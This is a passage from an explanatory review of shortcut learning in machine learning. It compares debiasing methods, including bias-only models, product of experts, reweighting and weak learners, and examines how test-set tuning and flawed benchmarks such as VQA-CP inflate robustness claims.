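| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Covering either shortcut alone lowered accuracy somewhat where only the other was misleading, but it raised worst-group accuracy by much more. When only the background was covered, however, making 5% of the edits bad lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

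PEEL also raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 94.1%. But it used the exact edits from which the benchmark was built, so its list was complete by design. A variant uses vision and language models to suggest shortcuts from the classifier's mistakes. It also reached 94.1% when choosing from the same exact edits, but only 72.0% when an image generator made the edits. On CelebA, the generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% from ordinary training. The suggested shortcuts were often right, but many of the generated edits did not change them.

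### How bias-only models differ from edits

Alavi applies the linear model to training on edited data, not to bias-only models, but in an ideal case the same rule holds for a product of experts. Dividing by the bias-only model's probabilities, as described earlier, amounts to subtracting its estimate of each listed shortcut's strength. If those estimates are exact and the features are independent given the label, the listed shortcuts disappear and the margin is the same as with edits. A calibrated bias-only model can therefore also produce the Whac-A-Mole effect.

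If the bias-only model is over-confident, even the guarantee for the worst group can fail. In the earlier example, suppose the bias-only model covers the first shortcut but gives that shortcut's label a probability of 97% instead of 82%. The shortcut's estimated strength is then 3.5 instead of 1.5, and the main model gives it a weight of −2. When the first shortcut points to the right label and the second points to the wrong one, the margin is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, which is lower than the worst margin before any correction, −2.5.

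The two methods also need different data. A bias-only model relies on training examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, and in UrbanCars both cues do so in only about 20 of the 8,000 training images. Editing can create as many such examples as the developer wants, even if the cue always points to the right label in the original data. But it requires changing the cue without changing the correct label, which is often impossible when the cue is a word like "not".

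For text, the results so far do not clearly favour either method. Alavi trained on MNLI with 12 families of automatic rewrites and tested on HANS. Using all 12 raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%, while using PEEL to select among them gave only 62.4%. The 5.7-point gain from using all 12 is between the gains of 4.4 and 7.4 points that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues obtained with overlap features and their two losses, although the models and baselines differ. The variant that searches the model's mistakes for shortcuts confirmed only style features in MNLI and missed word overlap.

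## Tuning and claiming robustness without out-of-distribution data

Training against a bias-only model assumes that the developer has no data from the setting where the main model will be used. The developer must still choose how strongly to correct for the shortcut, which depends on the exponent γ in the debiased focal loss and on the weight λ of the entropy penalty in learned-mixin. Every method also needs a learning rate and a stopping point.

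Researchers can't make these choices using ordinary validation data, because the setting with the best validation score will tend to be the weakest correction. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised γ for InferSent on SNLI, accuracy fell on the ordinary test set but rose, over a wide range of γ, on the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Choosing γ by validation accuracy would have led to γ = 0, which is ordinary training.

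### How the early studies chose their settings

Clark and colleagues wanted to tune λ on a development set with a shift related, but not identical, to the test set's. None of their datasets has one, so they followed earlier work and tuned on the test sets, which they call "an important caveat". They chose 0.36 for VQA-CP, 0.03 for HANS and 2.0 for Adversarial SQuAD. The largest value is nearly 70 times the smallest, a difference a developer could hardly have guessed without the test sets.

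How much this matters depends on the task. On VQA-CP, the tuned penalty accounted for only 3.4 points of learned-mixin's 12.9-point gain. On Adversarial SQuAD, learned-mixin produced no gain without the penalty, so its entire gain depends on a penalty weight chosen with access to the test answers.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues kept γ at 2 in their main experiments. They report that this value works well but don't say which data they based this on. With it, the model scored 69.3% on HANS. For a fair comparison with Clark and colleagues, they then tried five values, evidently judging them on HANS. The best, γ = 3, scored 72.0%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. Choosing γ on the test set therefore raised the HANS score by about 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the tuned runs.

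They also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve other datasets. They chose the strength of the correction using each target's development set, because the targets share SNLI's shortcuts to different degrees. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten datasets and did not rise on the two versions of MNLI, whose shortcuts closely resemble SNLI's. These results are useful to a developer with a few hundred labelled examples from the target, but much less so to one who has none, because the right strength depended on the target.

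### A method without a selection rule is incomplete

Researchers in domain generalisation face the same difficulty. They train a model on several domains, such as photos and cartoons, and test it on a domain it has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, because it too requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. The paper considers a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings.

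They compared three such rules. One scores each candidate on held-out examples from the training domains. Another leaves out each training domain in turn and scores the candidate on the missing one. The "oracle" rule scores candidates on the test domain. They limited each method to 20 looks at the test domain under this rule, and didn't consider it a valid way to benchmark. The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST, where the correlation between a digit's colour and its label varies between domains.

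| Data that chose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimization is far ahead only when the settings are chosen using data from the test domain. Averaged across all seven image datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the rules for choosing settings.

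*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from this that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are more cautious, acknowledging that some competing methods might also improve with the larger network and stronger data augmentation that set their ordinary baseline apart from most earlier work.

Information about the test domain can enter through pretrained weights as well as through tuning. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization does not address these weights, which may already reflect data much like the test domain. The same concern applies to any bias-only study that starts from a pretrained model.

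### Reweighting the data a developer already has

A developer with a single source of data has no domains to leave out, but can often find validation examples in which a named shortcut misleads. Shrestha and colleagues define a score that gives such examples more or less weight. If p_g is the share of group g in the data and Acc_g is the model's accuracy on that group, then

Acc(α) = (sum of p_g^α · Acc_g) / (sum of p_g^α), over all groups g.

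With α = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With α = 0, every group counts equally, and with a negative α the rare groups count most.

Suppose a cue is right in 90% of validation examples and wrong in the rest, and a developer has to choose between two models. The first is 95% accurate where the cue is right and 40% accurate where it is wrong. The second scores 88% and 70%.

| Weighting | First model | Second model |
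|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (training mix) | 89.5% | 86.2% |
| α = 0 (equal groups) | 67.5% | 79.0% |
| α = −1 (inverted mix) | 45.5% | 71.8% |

The second model does better whenever α is below about 0.66. So the choice depends on an assumption about the test distribution, but that assumption can be rough.

Real methods were more sensitive to tuning. Shrestha and colleagues trained each method with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then selected a model for each of seven values of α from −1 to 2. On CelebA, test accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, varied most for RUBi, worst-group training and group upweighting, the same three methods that benefit from the gender label. Accuracy varied little for two other methods, but neither improved on ordinary training. On Biased MNIST, methods worked only with certain settings, and with other settings they did worse on both common and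 rare groups.

They also failed to reproduce the published CelebA results for Learning from Failure. With its default setting, the method reached 86% on the rarest group but did badly on the other groups.

Reweighting is probably the best selection rule for a developer with a named shortcut and no outside data. But it needs enough counterexamples to measure accuracy on them. MNLI's training set has only 261 counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut, and any held out for validation can't be used for training. The rule also can't detect damage from a shortcut that nobody has labelled.

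### When the bias-only model is fitted to the test

The design of the bias-only model can also draw on knowledge of the test set. The clearest case is the filtered TF-IDF model for Adversarial SQuAD, which leaves out pronouns and numbers and which Clark and colleagues describe as "more closely tailored to how the test set was constructed".

| Training | What the test set contributed | Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | Ordinary SQuAD (F1) |
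|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Product of experts, plain TF-IDF | The idea of the shortcut | 44.4 | 78.2 |
| Product of experts, filtered TF-IDF | Also the filter | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty, plain TF-IDF | Also λ, but not the filter | 48.3 | 74.1 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty, filtered TF-IDF | The filter and λ | 51.8 | 75.9 |

The headline gain is 9.3 points, but it falls to 1.9 without the filter and the tuned λ. Even 1.9 may overstate the gain possible without out-of-distribution data, since the suspicion about shared words came from published models' failures on Adversarial SQuAD.

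The larger figure can still be right as a measure of how well the method works when the developer knows the shortcut in detail. A company that has studied its own model's failures may have that knowledge, but a developer preparing for unknown data does not.

### VQA-CP and the guesser that won

In visual question answering, several groups were tuning to the same test set at once. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes three flaws in how researchers used VQA-CP.

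Most methods tested on the visual question answering benchmark VQA-CP exploit how it was built. Each combination of question type and answer appears in only the training set or the test set, so an answer that is common for its question type in training is rare in the test, and the two distributions are roughly inverses of each other. A method that uses the question type to decide which answers to avoid will do well here, but would need considerable rework if the shortcut were in, say, the images.

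Researchers also choose settings on the test set, since the benchmark has no validation set. This is worse than the same mistake on an ordinary benchmark, because the settings that suit the test can be very different from those that suit the training data. For example, suppose the answer to one type of yes/no question is "yes" 80% of the time in training but 20% of the time in the test, and the model can't tell the answer from the image. Always answering "yes", as it would learn to do in training, scores 20% on the test. Guessing evenly scores 50%, and always answering "no" scores 80%. Tuning the strength of the correction on this test will therefore push it past the point where the shortcut is gone, until the model has learned the opposite shortcut.

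The usual check for lost in-distribution accuracy, retraining the model on VQA v2, misses this. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, and "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so a method that avoids the usual answer loses little accuracy there.

To show what these habits allow, Teney, Kafle and colleagues built a guesser that uses no images. It draws each answer with a probability inversely proportional to how often that answer occurs with the question type in training. They also tried a trained model that never gives its highest-scoring answer. A more serious method, the random-image penalty, pairs questions with random images during training and lowers the score of the correct answer for those pairs.

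In the next table, "held-out" means 8,000 questions set aside from VQA-CP's training data, and "other" means questions whose answer is not "yes", "no" or a number.

| Method | Held-out | VQA-CP test | Test, yes/no | Test, other | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% | 59.9% |
| Inverted guesser | 24.4% | 31.8% | 83.3% | 0.02% | 27.5% |
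| Favourite answer forbidden | 30.9% | 40.6% | 82.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Random-image penalty, weight 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% | 59.2% |
| Random-image penalty, weight 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 83.9% | 44.2% | 57.2% |

The guesser scored higher on yes-or-no questions than every published method in the comparison, the best of which had reached 72.8%. It also scored highest on questions about numbers, with 49.3%. On held-out yes-or-no questions it scored only 55.4%, while random guessing gets about 65% on VQA v2, presumably because the scoring gives credit for both answers when annotators disagreed.

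The two rows for the random-image penalty matter more in practice, because this method resembles the published ones. Weight 12 has the best overall test score, higher than the 52.0% of learned-mixin with its penalty. But its gain comes from yes-or-no questions, and it does no better than ordinary training on the others, where weight 5 gives a small gain. Weight 12 appears to lower the in-distribution score by 2.7 points when the model is retrained on VQA v2, but the drop measured on the held-out questions is 10.5 points.

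Teney, Kafle and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same model on both held-out and test questions, and judging it by the "other" questions, which are much harder to game. By that standard, progress on VQA-CP was modest. Learned-mixin with its penalty scored 47.0% on these questions, about three points more than the ordinary model in the table, although the two come from different implementations.

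Their criticism goes a little too far in one respect. A developer with good reason to expect answer frequencies to change is justified in training a model to ignore them, and a question-only model is a sensible way to do it. The method becomes a problem when it relies on the frequencies being reversed, because few real applications would justify that assumption.

### What remains inside a model that passes

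Passing a challenge set shows that a model's answers on those examples have changed, but not whether its internal representations still encode the cue. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested this in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They trained BERT in the ordinary way and with several bias-only methods, then trained a linear probe on the vector that each resulting model passes to its final classifier. The probe predicted whether the example contains the cue, for instance whether all words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.

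A probe's accuracy can be misleading, so they also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers to someone who has the vectors. Their score, compression, is

compression = (number of examples · log₂ 2) / (bits needed with the vectors).

Half of the examples contain the cue, so without the vectors, it takes one bit to encode whether an example contains it, and compression is 1. A compression of 4 means that a quarter of a bit per example is enough, because the vectors contain most of that information.

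| BERT trained on MNLI | Compression for word overlap | HANS accuracy, non-entailed overlap examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% |
| Confidence regularisation, BERT trained on few examples | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, very small BERT | 4.9 | 74.0% |

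Every method improved accuracy on HANS and also made word overlap easier to read from the model. Raising γ in the focal loss from 1 to 4 made it easier still. The effect seems fairly specific to this cue, since nine general sentence properties, such as tense, were about as easy to read as after ordinary training.

Mendelson and Belinkov also report that the cues tend to be easier to read from the more robust models, though the evidence for this is weak. The correlation is positive for six of their seven combinations of cue and dataset, but each is based on six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant by itself. The main finding also has exceptions. On SNLI, two of the methods made word overlap slightly harder to read, and Joshi and colleagues found only small changes in either direction in a similar test on RoBERTa.

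The result is understandable, because a model has to recognise high overlap whether it relies on it or discounts it. As Mendelson and Belinkov say, keeping the information isn't necessarily bad, and negation, for example, is plainly useful for NLI. But it would be inaccurate to describe such a model as free of the cue, and retraining its final layer on similar data could easily bring the shortcut back.

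### Learning a shortcut and failing because of it

The opposite mistake is to treat any sign of a shortcut as a prediction of failure. Hongmin Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, separates the two using a model with only two binary features: a stable feature that matches the label equally often in every dataset, and a shortcut whose reliability varies between datasets. The features are independent given the label.

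If the stable feature is always right, logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights still gives the shortcut some weight. The stable feature always gets more weight, so the classifier makes no mistakes on any dataset, even though the shortcut affects its scores.

If the stable feature is sometimes wrong, the classifier switches to following the shortcut as soon as the shortcut is the more accurate of the two in training. What happens next depends on the test data:

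extra test error = accuracy of the stable feature − accuracy of the shortcut, both on the test data.

In Li's simulation, the stable feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training, so with enough data the classifier follows the shortcut. The classifier does worse than chance on a test set where the shortcut is right 35% of the time, but it is 7.5 points more accurate than the stable feature on one where the shortcut is right 85% of the time.

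A setting with two binary features is much simpler than language, and Li warns against applying the formulas elsewhere. But the distinction holds more widely. With only in-distribution data, a developer can often show that a model relies on a cue, but not whether this reliance will hurt its performance in use. A good score on new data doesn't prove that the model avoids the shortcut either, because the shortcut may still work on that data.

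### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts at all?

That last possibility appears to be common. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, observe that ordinary training often does best on popular out-of-distribution benchmarks, and that models with better in-distribution accuracy usually do better on them too. If shortcuts were doing harm, we would expect the reverse. They attribute the pattern to benchmarks whose shortcuts don't shift in a harmful way, so a high score isn't evidence of robustness to those shortcuts.

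Averaging over a whole test set can hide the harm. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks and found coherent subsets of test examples on which better in-distribution accuracy no longer goes with better out-of-distribution accuracy.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.) gives a condition for a reliable test: the misleading correlation should be reversed, or at least much weaker, in the test data. VQA-CP meets this condition very well, but the inverted guesser still scored well on it. A test with a reversed correlation penalizes models that follow the shortcut but rewards models that follow its opposite, so it needs to be paired with a test in which the shortcut still holds.

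Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods and found that the benchmarks disagree. The best method on Waterbirds, where backgrounds predict the type of bird, is the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They propose that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with those that pose a similar difficulty. They measure this difficulty as

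K = log (likelihood of the worst group's labels under a reweighted model / their likelihood under an ordinary model).

The reweighted model uses group upweighting, and a high K means that avoiding the shortcut helps a lot on the worst group.

MultiNLI, with negation as the shortcut, meets the first two conditions but fails the third. This failure would be a problem for much of the work on NLI, but the result is uncertain. K depends on the type of model, and Bell and colleagues note that values for BERT and for image networks aren't comparable. MultiNLI is one of only two text benchmarks in their study, so they had almost nothing suitable to compare it with. They also don't examine HANS or the hard subsets, which most bias-only studies rely on.

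For a new dataset, they suggest computing K and using whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In their eight trials, this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of only about 0.35 points over using the method with the best overall record. It helped in six cases and hurt in two, once by 3.6 points. Computing K also requires group labels, so the developer must already have named the shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) similarly criticizes the benchmarks for mostly covering narrow tasks with groups and cues known beforehand.

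### What an honest claim states

A paper that claims robustness should first name the shortcuts precisely enough for someone else to rebuild the bias-only model. For example, "less reliant on the share of hypothesis words found in the premise" can be checked, whereas "robust to dataset bias" is too vague.

It should also explain how the developer learned of the shortcuts. A shortcut inferred from the annotators' instructions is better evidence for the method than one taken from the test set's documentation, because only the first shows that someone could have named it in advance.

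It also matters which data researchers used to choose the settings, including the stopping point and the design of the bias-only model. Shrestha and colleagues ask researchers to disclose any use of the test distribution and to show results for other tuning distributions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say researchers should not compare a method tuned on the test domain with a baseline tuned without it.

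Results on shortcuts that were not on the list are the hardest to supply. Alavi's PEEL certificate, for example, explicitly excludes them. But a developer who knows of several shortcuts can leave one off the list, train against the rest, and measure how much the model still relies on the omitted one. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments with two bias-only models allow this comparison, although they had a different purpose.

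The next table applies these standards to some of the best-known results.

| Result | Source of the shortcut | What chose the strength | Effect on a shortcut left off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD, 42.5 → 51.8 (Clark and colleagues) | Failures on the test, and how its sentences were written | The test set | Not reported |
| VQA-CP, 39.2% → 52.1% (Clark and colleagues) | The question types that define the split | The test set | Not reported |
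| HANS, 61.9% → 69.3% (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | The rules published with HANS | Fixed at γ = 2, for reasons not given | Hypothesis-only cues: 77.6% → 77.7% on MNLI hard |
| HANS, 61.9% → 72.0% (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | The rules published with HANS | HANS | Not reported |
| FEVER Symmetric, 56.5% → 66.3% (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | Earlier analysis of claims in FEVER | Nothing to tune in the plain product of experts | Not reported |

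The third row supports the claim that training against a word-overlap model, with the same γ as in the other main experiments, helped on HANS but did almost nothing about the shortcuts in the hypothesis. It doesn't show that a developer who had never heard of HANS would have done as well.

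## Replacing the list with the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn

A developer who can't name the shortcuts can still build a bias-only model by training a learner too weak for the real task, hoping it learns only shortcuts. Most research still starts from a named shortcut. In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers on models whose predictions depend on an unwanted attribute. In 246 papers the researchers knew the attribute and had labels for it, in 8 they knew it but had no labels, and in 30 they didn't know it.

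### A smaller model

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned TinyBERT, a pretrained model with 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for BERT, which has 110 million parameters. They then froze TinyBERT and used it as the bias-only model in an ordinary product of experts, with BERT as the main model.

To see what TinyBERT had learned, the researchers sorted 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 46% of them, it had predicted contradiction, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation word. In 51%, it had predicted entailment, mostly when the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. TinyBERT had found MNLI's two best-known shortcuts, although nobody had specified them in advance. It also tended to predict contradiction for hypotheses with words like "dull" and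 "boring", a cue that was not on the researchers' list.

Training against TinyBERT raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.8% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 raised MNLI accuracy to 83.3%, while HANS accuracy fell only slightly, to 67.9%.

The method was much less effective against cues in the hypothesis. On the SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, the plain product lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 78.1%, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had raised it from 80.5% to 82.2% with a hypothesis-only model. TinyBERT takes both sentences as input, so it probably also learned to use evidence that the main model needed.

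### A model that has seen little data

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used a bias-only model the same size as the main model but trained it on very little data. For MNLI, they trained BERT on 2,000 random examples for three epochs, then recorded its predictions on the rest of the training set. Any of the losses described earlier can use these predictions.

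They first tested the idea by planting a cue, a label code, in 30% of MNLI's examples. The code was correct in 60% to 90% of these. Early in training, BERT was almost always right on test examples with a correct code and almost always wrong on those with an incorrect one.

A product of experts with this shallow model scored 68.5% on HANS, slightly above the 67.9% with Clark and colleagues' overlap model, but its MNLI accuracy was 2.2 points lower. Utama and colleagues think the shallow model flags more examples, which leaves the main model less to learn from.

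Their remedy is annealing, which makes the shallow model's predictions less confident as training proceeds. They raise its probabilities to a power that falls steadily from 1 to 0.8, then renormalise them. This recovered 1.2 points on MNLI but lowered the HANS score by 1.7. When they let the power fall to zero on the Quora question pairs, the main model relied on word overlap as much as it had originally.

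A weak learner might also cover several shortcuts at once. Utama and colleagues trained on MNLI with confidence regularisation and tested on four other NLI datasets. The shallow model raised accuracy by 1.1 points on average and the overlap model by 0.4, with losses on two of the four. The difference is small but consistent with the shallow model covering more shortcuts.

### Two models trained together

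Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, returned to the problem a year after their work on named shortcuts. They train a small model and a large one at the same time and use only the large one at test time. If s_k and m_k are the two models' outputs for label k and p_k is the label's frequency, the loss is

−log c_y − 0.2 · log a_y, with c_k ∝ m_k · s_k · p_k and a_k ∝ s_k · p_k.

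The second term rewards the small model for predicting the label by itself. The small model therefore tends to learn the simple patterns, and the large model has to learn the patterns that the small one can't represent.

This doesn't stop the large model from learning the simple patterns too, so the method also pushes the two models to be independent given the label. On every batch, it fits a separate small classifier to each model's output, so that each classifier predicts the label as well as it can from that output alone. If both outputs contain the same information, the product counts it twice, so training can lower the loss by removing it from one of them.

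Independence raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 59.1% to 68.4%. It hardly mattered on HANS, and results on a test with animal photos were slightly better without it.

Clark and colleagues also tried training the small model first and freezing it, as in their earlier work. This method always did badly, sometimes scoring close to chance. Their small models were strong enough to learn much of the real task when trained alone, whereas Sanh and colleagues' TinyBERT was much weaker than its main model.

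### Two methods from vision

Learning from Failure, which did best on Biased MNIST, comes from Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*. It trains two networks of the same size in parallel. The biased network minimises

(1 − p_y^q) / q,

where p_y is its probability for the correct label and q is between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by p_y^q. With q = 0.5, an example whose correct label has a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, while one at 0.04 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on whatever it already finds easy.

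The main network weights each example by

loss of the biased network / (loss of the biased network + loss of the main network).

If the losses are 0.1 and 0.9, the weight is 0.1. If they are 3 and 1, it is 0.75. The method needs the special loss. On coloured digits where colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, the method scored 74.0% with the special loss and 49.9% with ordinary cross-entropy, about the same as a network trained in the usual way.

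*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), called JTT in the UrbanCars experiments, is simpler. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model from scratch on data that contains each of these examples many times and every other example once.

Part of the benefit seems to come from balancing the labels. On Waterbirds, only 23% of training images show water birds, and the error set includes many images of water birds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

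### Weak learners against named shortcuts

The next table compares weak learners with methods given information about the shortcut. For HANS, FEVER and the tests by Clark and colleagues, the last column shows results from training with a hand-specified bias-only model. For the others, it shows results from worst-group training with shortcut labels.

| Test | Weak-learner method | Ordinary training | Weak learner | Named shortcut |
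|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Sanh and colleagues | 62.4% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| HANS | Utama and colleagues | 61.5% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| HANS | Clark and colleagues | 61.0% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| MNLI hard | Clark and colleagues | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| FEVER Symmetric | Sanh and colleagues | 55.1% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| VQA-CP v2 | Clark and colleagues | 57.7% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Animals on misleading backgrounds | Clark and colleagues | 78.4% | 80.0% | 87.7% |
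| Coloured digits, colour right in 99.5% of training images | Nam and colleagues | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | Liu and colleagues | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI, worst group | Liu and colleagues | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |

Two of the three weak learners do as well as naming the shortcut on HANS, though scores there vary a lot between runs. Naming the shortcut works better on most other tests. The gap on FEVER is probably overstated, because other groups got less than 66.3% with the same kind of claim-only model.

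Naming the shortcut can also lower in-distribution accuracy more than assuming it is easy to learn. On ordinary MNLI data, Clark and colleagues' hypothesis-only ensemble scored 76.9%, while their mixed-capacity method scored 83.3%. They suggest that the mixed-capacity method may remove only part of the shortcut.

### The assumption that replaces the list

These methods still depend on prior knowledge, but of a more general kind. The developer assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, instead of naming a particular shortcut such as word overlap. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and add that nothing guarantees it. Nam and colleagues call it a "yes/no type of knowledge", since someone only has to judge whether the dataset fits the assumption. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) also accepts that a method for unknown shortcuts needs some assumption, but objects that being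 easy to learn is only an indirect sign of a shortcut.

Nam and colleagues show that the effect of a shortcut depends on whether it is easier to learn than the task. When the task was to recognise digits and colour was the shortcut, accuracy on balanced test data fell from 96.4% to 50.3%. When colour was the task and the digit was the shortcut, accuracy stayed at 100%. Ordinary training needs no correction in the second case, and a weak learner would learn the task itself. EIIL had this problem in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where it did far worse than ordinary training when colour was the stable feature.

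Recent theory describes when the assumption holds. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network whose inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, and the third entry is a shortcut that usually matches the label. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If counterexamples are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails, even after enough training that the network would have learned the task had there been no shortcut. They also have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the task too when counterexamples are a fixed share of the data.

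That proof covers a shortcut that is simpler than the task by construction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a different simplified model. The network learns the shortcut faster if

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the real feature, and α is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. At α = 0.9 the shortcut has to be at least 1.25 times as strong as the real feature, and at α = 0.75 twice as strong. So a moderately reliable cue can be a shortcut without being learned first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) limits its analysis to shortcuts that emerge early and treats them as one class among others.

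### Shortcuts that are hard to learn

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built datasets in which they could set the difficulty of the shortcut and the real feature separately. When the shortcut was much easier, the network learned it in a distinct early phase, and Just Train Twice picked out the counterexamples. With another family of functions, which networks learn piece by piece, the network learned the shortcut and the real feature at the same time. The suspected counterexamples then overlapped poorly with the true ones (the intersection was always less than half of the union), and upweighting the suspected ones did not improve worst-group accuracy.

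Clark and colleagues expect complex shortcuts to do less harm because models are less likely to learn them. Qiu and colleagues found that even a shortcut almost as complex as the real feature made models learn that feature more slowly, which lowers accuracy when data is limited. They also argue that the usual benchmarks favour very easy shortcuts. If so, the results in the table above overstate how well the methods will work on new datasets.

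Still, a shortcut that involves several parts of the input isn't always hard to learn. Clark and colleagues encoded the label of a digit image in a pair of coloured stripes, neither of which was informative alone. Their small network could learn the code, and accuracy rose from 88.8% to 92.4%.

### Real evidence that is easy to learn

A weak learner can't distinguish a shortcut from legitimate evidence that is just as easy to learn. For example, a model can learn without using the image that the answer to a "How many" question should be a number. Clark and colleagues therefore used the small model at test time to rule out answers to which it assigned extremely low probability. They set the threshold so that it would remove the right answer in fewer than 0.1% of in-distribution questions. Ruling out these answers raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 66.1% to 68.4%.

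Reading comprehension may have a similar problem. Sanh and colleagues found that a plain product of experts raised F1 on Adversarial SQuAD from 54.0 to 54.9 but lowered it on ordinary SQuAD from 88.7 to 83.1. Adding the ordinary loss raised these scores to 56.8 and 86.5. They suspect that the weak learner had picked up useful information here that the main model needed to keep.

### Wrong labels that look like counterexamples

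A weak learner also gets mislabelled examples wrong. If a shortcut fails on 1% of the training data and another 2% has wrong labels, about two thirds of the errors made by a model that follows the shortcut come from wrong labels. Nam and colleagues support their method with the finding that networks learn randomly labelled examples late, but the method also recognises counterexamples by how late the network learns them.

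A product of experts makes this worse. Suppose there are two labels, and the weak learner gives the recorded label a probability of 0.7%. Even when the main model gives that label 99.3%, the product is only 50%, so training still pushes the main model strongly toward it. If the label is wrong, the main model learns the mistake with high confidence. Sanh and colleagues located TinyBERT's confident errors on a map of how models learn each example, and found them in the region known to contain many mislabelled examples.

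*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) adapts a tool for detecting wrong labels to find counterexamples, which resemble mislabeled examples, and works out the conditions under which this succeeds. This doesn't help a developer whose data contains both wrong labels and counterexamples.

It is unclear how much harm noise does in practice. In MultiNLI, only 2.2% of the examples that Just Train Twice upweighted came from the worst group, yet accuracy on that group rose by almost five points. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues replaced each error with a random image from the same group, and accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The mix of groups evidently mattered more than the individual errors, at least on that dataset.

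### Choosing how weak the learner should be

These methods require choosing the weak learner's size, stopping time or amount of training data, and the results are sensitive to that choice. When the weak learner had 41 million parameters instead of 4 million, Sanh and colleagues' main model was right on 97% of HANS's non-entailed pairs but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its MNLI accuracy was 28%, below chance. On UrbanCars, training the weak learner for one more epoch changed which of the two shortcuts Just Train Twice corrected.

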